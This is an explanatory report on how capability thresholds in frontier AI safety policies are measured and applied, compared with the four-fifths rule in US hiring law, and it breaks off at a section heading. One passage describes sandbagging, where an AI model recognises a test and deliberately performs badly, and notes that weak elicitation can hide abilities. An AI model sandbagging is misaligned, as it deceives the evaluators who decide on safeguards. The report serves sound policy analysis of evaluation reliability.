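# How reliable are bright-line thresholds in frontier AI safety policies?

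## What capability thresholds are and what they trigger

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Three current examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in September 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

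Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is being able to help an ordinary science graduate make a biological weapon. A model reaches a threshold if someone who tried could get that level of ability from it, whatever its developers built it for.

A developer that sets a capability threshold promises that if a model reaches a certain ability, specified protections will be in place before the model is released or trained further. Making the promise conditional is practical because people who disagree about whether or when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does. Safeguards are also expensive and get in the way of legitimate users, so a developer has reason to delay them until there is something to guard against. But the promise protects people only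 to the extent that the developer can tell when a model has reached the threshold. The tests for this are incomplete and noisy, and the developer often runs them itself.

In practice, several steps come between a model and the consequence that a capability threshold triggers, and most of them involve discretion, although on paper the threshold looks like a bright-line rule, one whose full consequence takes effect at a single fixed point.

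### One threshold from wording to safeguards

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

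Under the threshold's written definition, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Testers therefore have to measure a model's effect against a 2021 baseline that they can no longer observe directly.

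Letting novices try to make a pathogen with a model's help would be too dangerous, so testers use proxy tests, which stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's questions, written by specialists, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. Each automated test has what OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Such a score is a cutoff, which people treat as evidence of the ability described in the policy. The ability itself is the threshold. OpenAI can add slower and more expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never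 refuses, with the best supporting software they have. Trying to get a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and may ask for more research. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the cutoffs do not bind it. A score above the cutoff shows only that the model may have reached High, and scores below it allow the group to conclude that the model has not, but do not require it to. Company leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The first models to go through version 2 of the framework were o3 and o4-mini, in 2025. In their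 system card, the document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed the results and placed both models below High in all three areas.

If the group had decided otherwise, the fourth step would have followed. A model rated High in biology needs security controls against theft while OpenAI develops it, and protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. Those protections might include refusals that withstand manipulation, user monitoring, or access limited to people OpenAI has reason to trust. The same group judges whether these protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

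The group's decision is the closest thing to a bright line in this sequence. Once the group designates a model High, the policy fairly clearly requires safeguards before deployment. No similarly clear rule links a model's score to that designation. Outsiders also can't check the cutoffs against the policy because, as the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the policy gives no details of the capability tests. Those details appear, if anywhere, in system cards.

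The framework is also due for replacement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing text to designate its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from early October to November 9.

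### Three developers, three sets of lines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 8, 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one automating research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track. Google also tracks harmful manipulation, which OpenAI moved out of its framework in 2025.

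Companies set different thresholds even for the same risk. The lower of Anthropic's weapons thresholds covers systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain *and deploy* a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level requires only that novices can create a known threat. A model that gives good laboratory advice but is poor at everything after that could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's. Anthropic's upper threshold covers models that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's upper threshold, its Critical level, covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete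 the whole engineering cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment.

The threshold definitions are almost entirely qualitative and use words like "significantly" and "meaningful". The few numbers in them mostly concern AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic has a comparable test, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and also considers whether models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. These numbers describe the state of a company or the whole field, and no benchmark measures them directly.

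Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its early policy was more exact. It specified how much computing power should go into elicitation (1 percent), set a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling, and relied on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped all of these in October 2024, arguing that particular methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. It instead required an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold. The current policy still emphasizes argument, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Making that case has become harder. In February 2026, when it placed its model Claude Opus 4.6 below a research-automation threshold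 in the policy then in force, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Google's current framework, version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026 and follows three earlier editions listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Google sets them by tracing foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete one. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe risks in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and machine-learning research with misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) already assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for these weapons.

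Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, which the other two do less explicitly. These are designed to trigger an alert if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. An alert can draw on expert opinion as well as test results, so the threshold need not be a number. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. The plan can also consist of moving the alert threshold, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. There are good reasons to allow this, since a test can turn out to be too easy. But it means Google can move a threshold that its own model has reached, and Google itself notes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

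What a threshold triggers also varies between companies. Google's update raised the recommended security for misuse risks to what it calls Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes this as the second level of a scale from the research organization RAND, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. At its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its existing filters, access controls and security. It separately lists measures the whole industry ought to take but declines to commit to taking them on its own, part of a wider move in 2026 away from binding levels. All three companies leave room for what competitors do, so their response to a crossed threshold is also partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous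 model with weaker ones, provided it says so publicly and remains the more protective of the two. Google may take into account what other public models can already do, and Anthropic may rely on a similar argument if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approve.

Laws have begun to require safety frameworks, but they leave developers to set the thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more demanding about thresholds. Under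 Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment. They must justify the width of that margin themselves. Companies have tended to respond to these rules in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May for the Californian and European rules, explains that the company's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

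### Estimates and errors

A threshold concerns what a model can do, but a test measures only what it did on certain tasks and occasions. Suppose a test consists of 50 tasks drawn at random from a very large pool, and a model solves 30 of them. Its score of 60 percent is an estimate of what statisticians call the true value, which is the unknown share of the entire pool that the model would solve. Another 50 tasks might have given the same model 54 or 68 percent. This variation, which comes from testing only some tasks, runs or people, is called sampling variance.

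A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty chance adds to a score. It is a range calculated from the results by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the true value a stated proportion of the time, usually 95 percent. For 30 successes out of 50, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 46 to 73 percent. If the cutoff were 65 percent, the model would have scored below it, but the data would be compatible with a true value on either side. The interval accounts only for chance variation. It does not account for weak elicitation, which lowers every score however many tasks there are, or for the difference between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it.

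A developer that has to act on such evidence can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The model is over the threshold | The model is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer treats it as over** | Correct: safeguards where they are due | False alarm: safeguards that were not needed |
| **The developer treats it as below** | Miss: a dangerous model without the safeguards | Correct: no extra safeguards |

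OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", terms that correspond to the errors in the table. Recall is the share of models truly over the threshold that the tests flag, so high recall means few misses. Precision is the share of flagged models that are truly over the threshold, so high precision means few of the flags are false alarms. Both are sensible aims, but they are hard to verify because calculating either requires knowing which models are truly over the threshold, and developers who knew that would not need the tests.

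The two errors also affect different people. A false alarm delays the developer, costs it money and inconveniences its customers. A miss could harm a great many people who had no part in the decision, while the developer, which makes the decision, would bear only a fraction of that harm. With a given test, reducing one error increases the other, because a lower cutoff catches more of the models that are over the threshold but also delays more of those that are not.

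## The four-fifths rule and how far the comparison holds

The four-fifths rule is a fixed cutoff that US federal agencies have applied to noisy hiring data since the 1970s. They use it to check whether a method of choosing employees, such as an exam or an interview, works against people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group. Statisticians, psychologists and lawyers have criticized the rule for nearly as long as agencies have used it. It appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in August 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination.

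The agencies needed such a test because of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately kept out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The Court held that such a practice could break the law even if the employer had not intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the Guidelines call it adverse impact. But almost any hiring method produces some difference between groups, so the agencies had to decide how large a difference should concern them.

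### The arithmetic

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who got the job divided by the number who applied. The rule compares each group's rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 80 men and 50 women apply, and the employer hires 48 men and 21 women. The men's selection rate is 48/80 = 0.60 and the women's is 21/50 = 0.42, so the ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact. In most cases, the Guidelines then treat the hiring method as discriminatory unless the employer validates it with evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance.

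If the employer had hired three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The Guidelines do not cover that case, because they mention only ratios below or above four-fifths.

The four-fifths rule is also less of a bright line than it looks, because Section 4D of the Guidelines, in the version that the EEOC (2024) maintained, allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. If there are too few applicants for a reliable answer, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at what happened when other employers used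 the same method in similar circumstances.

These exceptions are necessary because the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. For the 80 men and 50 women, that probability is about 4.5 percent under a standard chi-squared test and about 6.9 percent with a common correction for small samples. So data with a ratio well below the cutoff can narrowly reach or narrowly miss significance, depending on the version of the test. At a much larger employer, the opposite can happen. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women get jobs, the ratio is 0.90, well above the cutoff, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

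Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, acknowledged that the rule is intuitive and its arithmetic simple, but found many ambiguities in its definition and use. One comes from comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. An employer that hires 97 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a ratio of 0.93 and passes easily. But it rejects 3 percent of men and 10 percent of women, so women are more than three times as likely to be rejected. The Guidelines specify selection rates, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer them to rejection rates.

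The choice of comparison group can matter as much. If two people from a third group had also applied in the first example and both had been hired, that group's rate would be 100 percent. On a literal reading of the rule, the men's ratio would then be 0.60, and only the exception for small numbers would keep the employer from failing the test.

The result also depends on which part of the hiring process is measured. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 each pass separately, but together they give 0.72. A process can also pass overall despite an exam with a ratio of 0.70, if a later interview favors the group the exam held back. Under the Guidelines, the agencies usually do not expect an employer to examine the individual stages if the whole process shows no adverse impact.

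### From rule of thumb to definition

No official justification for the 80 percent figure seems to survive. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to California guidance from 1972 and could find only an anecdotal account of how the drafters chose it. According to that account, one camp wanted 70 percent, another wanted 90, and they compromised on 80. Some of the drafters also wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the officials who would enforce the guidance could not realistically carry one out. The drafters therefore put the simple ratio first, and an employer that passed it would not face a significance test.

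By 1974 federal officials were using the ratio to decide which government contractors to examine more closely. The EEOC also needed a way to choose among cases, since by one estimate it had up to 80,000 investigations a year. In questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and said it "is not intended as a legal definition."

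Courts have less use for such a shortcut because they decide one case at a time and the parties can hire experts. Watkins and Chen report that courts regard significance tests as more consistent and give them more weight, and that statistical training and computing power are far more available than in 1978. In one recent case, a federal court ruled that an employer could not defend itself merely by satisfying the four-fifths rule when other tests showed a significant difference. The federal office that oversees contractors, whose predecessor used the rule in 1974, no longer mentions it in its compliance manual.

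Significance tests also use a fixed threshold, usually 5 percent, and they often miss real differences when there are few applicants. Neither this threshold nor the four-fifths rule decides a court case on its own. Once a plaintiff has shown that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

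Computer scientists working on algorithmic fairness kept the ratio and left out most of this procedure. In the definition that Watkins and Chen criticize, which they take from Feldman and colleagues, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(YES | minority group) ÷ Pr(YES | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where Pr(YES | group) is the share of that group who receive the favorable outcome. The resemblance to section 4D is close enough to mislead. In the Guidelines a low ratio is evidence, but in this definition it is the finding itself. The definition makes no exception for small samples and leaves no room for the employer's defense. It compares a minority with a majority, whichever has the higher rate, and it counts a ratio of exactly 0.80 as a failure. Programmers then built the formula into widely used fairness software, including for decisions outside employment, although regulators had not extended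 the four-fifths rule to areas such as lending.

Watkins and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. They are persuasive on the legal point. A developer might reasonably use the ratio to compare two versions of a hiring system, but it cannot show whether either version breaks the law.

### The rule's legal standing in late 2026

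The federal government is now abandoning the rule, for reasons largely unrelated to sampling error. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability wherever possible. That December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI, which covers discrimination in federally funded programs. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to consider race when hiring.

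Other agencies acted on that opinion or moved in the same direction. The Office of Personnel Management removed the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. The Labor Department rescinded the regulations that contained its own copy, effective October 26, according to HR Daily Advisor. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned to issue its final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had apparently not published a final rule by early December. Until it does, its version of the Guidelines remains in effect.

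Rescinding the Guidelines would not end disparate-impact claims. Congress wrote that form of liability into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers. The Guidelines never had the standing of a statute either. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explained that Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. If the four-fifths rule disappears, courts will still have to decide when a difference between groups is large enough to matter, and they can still use significance tests to help.

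### The comparison with capability thresholds

The comparison between this rule and the thresholds in frontier safety policies is this report's own. It works only if the ratio of 0.80 is matched to a cutoff, such as one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, and adverse impact is matched to the capability threshold. The fairness researchers mistakenly treated the ratio as a definition of adverse impact, and anyone who treats a benchmark score as a direct measure of how dangerous a model is makes the same mistake.

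In both settings, people chose the number partly for convenience. California's drafters compromised between two camps, and Anthropic later dropped its sixfold buffer as too precise. Both numbers apply to estimates, since selection rates and test scores are both subject to sampling variance. An employer on the wrong side of the threshold may have to pay for a validation study, replace its hiring method or defend a lawsuit, and a developer may have to tighten security, delay a release or restrict who can use the model.

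The organization that would face the consequences of a bad result usually does the measuring too. Employers keep the hiring records and calculate the rates, and developers run many of their own tests. The Guidelines partly address this conflict of interest by requiring employers to keep records available for inspection. If an employer has not done so and employs disproportionately few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. Missing evidence also counts against the developer under Anthropic's policy, which requires an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, but Anthropic's own executives decide whether that case is good enough.

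These similarities are enough for the statistical criticism of the four-fifths rule to apply to AI thresholds too. The criticism is about using limited data to decide whether a true value is above or below a fixed threshold, and that problem is the same whether the data come from job applicants or test questions. The differences mostly affect how serious an error would be and whether more data would help.

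An employer that fails the four-fifths rule faces further inquiry but can still show that its hiring method is justified. OpenAI's cutoffs have a similar role, but a High designation triggers safeguards, and no court routinely reviews a decision that a model falls short of High. It is therefore especially important not to clear a model too easily at the screening stage, since a false alarm leads to more testing while a miss may end the investigation. California's original scheme had this weakness because an employer that passed the ratio did not have to face the better test. A developer would have the same problem if it stopped investigating whenever scores fell below the cutoff.

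The four-fifths rule also compares two groups that went through the same process, whereas most capability cutoffs are absolute levels. A comparison offers some protection against measurement problems. If an employer's interviewers are unusually strict with everyone, both selection rates fall and the ratio may hardly change. If a developer elicits a model's abilities poorly, the model's score falls and there is no second score to correct for it. This difference is smaller for studies that compare people who attempt a task with a model's help to people who attempt it without. As in hiring, the result of that comparison depends on whether it uses success rates or failure rates. A rise in the success rate from 97 to 99 percent barely increases successes but cuts failures by two-thirds.

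Job applicants do not ordinarily coordinate to change an employer's impact ratio, although the employer may manipulate it. An AI model, however, may recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could also sandbag by making too little effort to elicit the model's abilities. Methods designed for sampling error in hiring data do not protect against either problem. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low, because a model that holds back on 50 tasks can hold back on 5,000.

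The largest difference is that an employer's records describe decisions it has already made, while a capability test has to support a forecast of harm that may never have occurred, using tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. If an agency wants to know only whether men fared better than women last year, it can calculate both hiring rates from the employer's records, with no sampling error. It faces uncertainty when it asks whether the same hiring method would produce a similar gap again.

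The Guidelines set demanding standards for employers who make inferences of this kind. An employer that wants to keep an exam with an adverse impact can show that people who score well on it also perform well in the job, that the exam represents important parts of the work, or that it measures a characteristic the work requires. To validate a biological-weapons test in the first way, a developer would need to know how well a model's score predicted people's success in making weapons with its help. No developer can ethically collect that data, so the case for such a test has to rest largely on whether its questions represent the work and measure the right skills.

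## From a written threshold to a score on a test

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a biological weapon and deploy it. To turn that threshold into a test score, a tester has to decide which people to study, which tasks to give them, what to compare the model's help with, and how much help is significant. Adding more tasks or volunteers doesn't reduce the error caused by a poor decision on any of these.

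*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a trial that comes close to what the threshold describes. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

The result also depends on which novices take part. A person with a science degree may have spent three years in a microbiology laboratory or may have studied geology. Volunteers might give the trial a few afternoons, while someone who wanted a weapon might work at it for a year and get much better at questioning the model. Recruiting more volunteers would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct for these differences in background and time.

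The choice of tasks can change the result even more. Suppose an attack takes five steps, a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one alone, and the model raises each chance to 70 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 percent (0.5⁵) to about 17 percent (0.7⁵). A tester who measured one step would report that the model made success 1.4 times as likely, while one who measured the whole sequence would report that it made success more than five times as likely. But if novices almost always fail one of the steps and the model does not help with it, large gains on the other four add very little to the chance of completing all five.

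The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, but a tester could instead use today's search engines or the AI models already on the market. Suppose three successive models raise novices' success rate from 10 percent to 18, then 26, then 34. Each adds 8 points over the previous baseline, and a developer might call that insignificant each time, even though the last model adds 24 points over the original baseline.

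The tester must also decide how large an increase counts as "significant", which in the policy means important rather than statistically significant. A large enough trial could rule out chance as the cause of a rise from 10 to 11 percent, but someone would still have to judge whether one more success in every hundred attempts is tolerable.

Outsiders seldom see these decisions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of a developer reporting that an outside team found no added weapons ability above the threshold. Developers almost never publish the protocol behind such a claim or their reasons for choosing the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model is weak or the threshold is lenient.

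### An ability that nobody observes

Psychologists and education researchers have the same difficulty with intelligence, reading ability and other traits that they cannot observe. One approach, called measurement modelling, is to treat the trait as an unobserved quantity and each test as an indicator of it. Researchers then write down the link they are assuming between the two, so that other people can challenge it. A simple version for a capability test is:

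score = g(ability) − elicitation shortfall + sampling error

Here g is the assumed relationship between a model's ability and the average score it would get if testers drew out its best performance. The elicitation shortfall is how far the model falls below that best performance because of the testers' methods. Using four times as many tasks would halve the typical sampling error, but would not correct a mistaken g or reduce the shortfall.

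Testers cannot establish g from scores alone, so they have to argue for it, as an employer has to argue for an exam. Besides the content of the tasks, they might cite other evidence that agrees with the scores, such as how well novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help. But arguments that hold for people can fail for models. A written exam on laboratory methods is a decent indicator of a biologist's practical skill because people who know the material have usually also spent years at the bench. A model may have learned the same material entirely from text, so a high score doesn't show whether it could help a beginner work out why a cell culture keeps dying.

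Frontier safety policies depend on the link between a written threshold and a test score, but Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### When models pass the quick tests

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A laboratory trial the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic called this position a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

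A quick knowledge test is mainly informative when a model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing microbes is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, so a failure is evidence that the risk is low. A pass removes that evidence but doesn't show that the model could guide a novice.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence as models improve. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is over the threshold, and any model over it will pass the test. If only 10 percent of models below the threshold can pass, a pass raises the tester's estimate to about 71 percent. If 90 percent of them can pass, it raises the estimate only to about 22 percent. Researchers call this saturation. Once every new model passes, the result no longer helps a developer tell whether a model is over the threshold.

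Tests can saturate quickly. In the ARC Prize competition, the winning score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 percent in one year, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the organizers are already developing the next test in the series. Saturation is a particular problem for frontier safety policies. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that developers justify releasing a model partly by citing an upper bound on its risk. A test can supply such a bound only while models still fail some of it. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. That would avoid saturation, but a model's success at open mathematical problems is poor evidence about biological weapons, and a list of unsolved problems in weapons design would be dangerous to write.

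Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by treating the relevant models as if they were over the threshold, and has applied stronger safeguards to them since May 2025. This protects against wrongly judging one of its own models to be below the threshold. The company had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. Anthropic cited the ambiguity as a reason for loosening its policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher safeguards alone, which gives some reason for suspicion. But its account of the tests is plausible whatever its motives, since any developer with a knowledgeable model and a set of quick knowledge tests would have the same problem.

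### One model, 70 percent and 100 percent

Poor elicitation can produce a reassuringly low score even on a well-chosen test. One example is GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The OpenAI model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal.

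Both scores come from the same model, but the software around it was different. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two setups' scores differ by almost 30 points, which is much larger than a typical sampling error. If ARC-AGI-3 consisted of 50 independent tasks that a model either passed or failed, a score of 70.3 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points either way. The margin would be as large as the gap between the setups only if the test had about nine tasks.

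Adding more tasks would barely reduce the error. If the model's true ability is 100 percent, the standard setup's typical error from both sources combined would be 30.4 points with 50 tasks and 29.7 points with 5,000. With 5,000 tasks, the confidence interval would run from about 69 to 72 percent, so a developer with a cutoff of 85 percent would be very confident but wrong that the model's ability was below it.

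Other models show similar gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent on the standard setup and 97.5 percent on an adapted one. The setup can also change which model looks strongest, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored roughly 80 percent on the standard setup, beating GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had described the problem in July 2026, after it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Its overall score rose to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had good reason to look for the missing points, but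 a developer has less reason to do so when a low score lets it release a model without extra safeguards.

A partial remedy is to report how the score changes as the model does more reasoning, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card does. If the score has stopped rising, the testers may have come close to the model's best. But ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show that this can mislead. On the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 54.8, 59.3 and finally 62.7 percent at maximum effort. The shrinking gains might have led a tester to guess that the limit was in the mid-60s, but the same model reached 99.9 percent on the adapted setup. Such a curve shows only the effect of whatever the testers varied, and here they needed to vary the model's memory.

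François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts developers using different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost. A common setup is still useful for comparing developers. But the higher score is the relevant one for a capability threshold, which depends on what a determined user could get from the model. The 30-point gap may not carry over to biology tests, because memory matters a great deal in a long game and probably much less in a set of separate questions. Still, a developer usually can't know how far its own score falls short until someone finds a better setup.

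### Training compute, which is easy to count

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A developer can calculate it from its own hardware records without volunteers, expert graders or elicitation, so lawmakers have used it to decide which models their rules cover. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the cutoff is 10²⁵ operations for the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is over the European cutoff and under the Californian one, and hardly anyone would dispute the count.

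The weak part of a compute threshold is the link between compute and ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. A reply in the thread noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Even so, a cutoff of 10²⁶ would miss some of the most capable models in the world.

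Better training methods cause this drift by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European cutoff. A legislature that lowered its cutoff from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would gain about two years.

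Anthropic has recommended that change since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher cutoff alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also expected the lower cutoff to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

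OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a different quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better training methods as well as compute, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test setups.

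Loss can also start falling faster without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. The evaluation organization METR estimates that this has happened at OpenAI, where loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A limit on loss could therefore take effect too late for one model and too early for another.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use both compute and capability to decide which research papers their proposed disclosure rules would cover. The rules would apply to safety claims about any model over the legal compute cutoffs, and to papers that report tests for dangerous abilities, whatever the model's compute. They would therefore cover a small but dangerous model if someone had tested it. A regulator that wanted to use test results as a cutoff would still have to decide which people, tasks and baseline to use, and how much help should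 count.

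## Sampling variance near the cutoff

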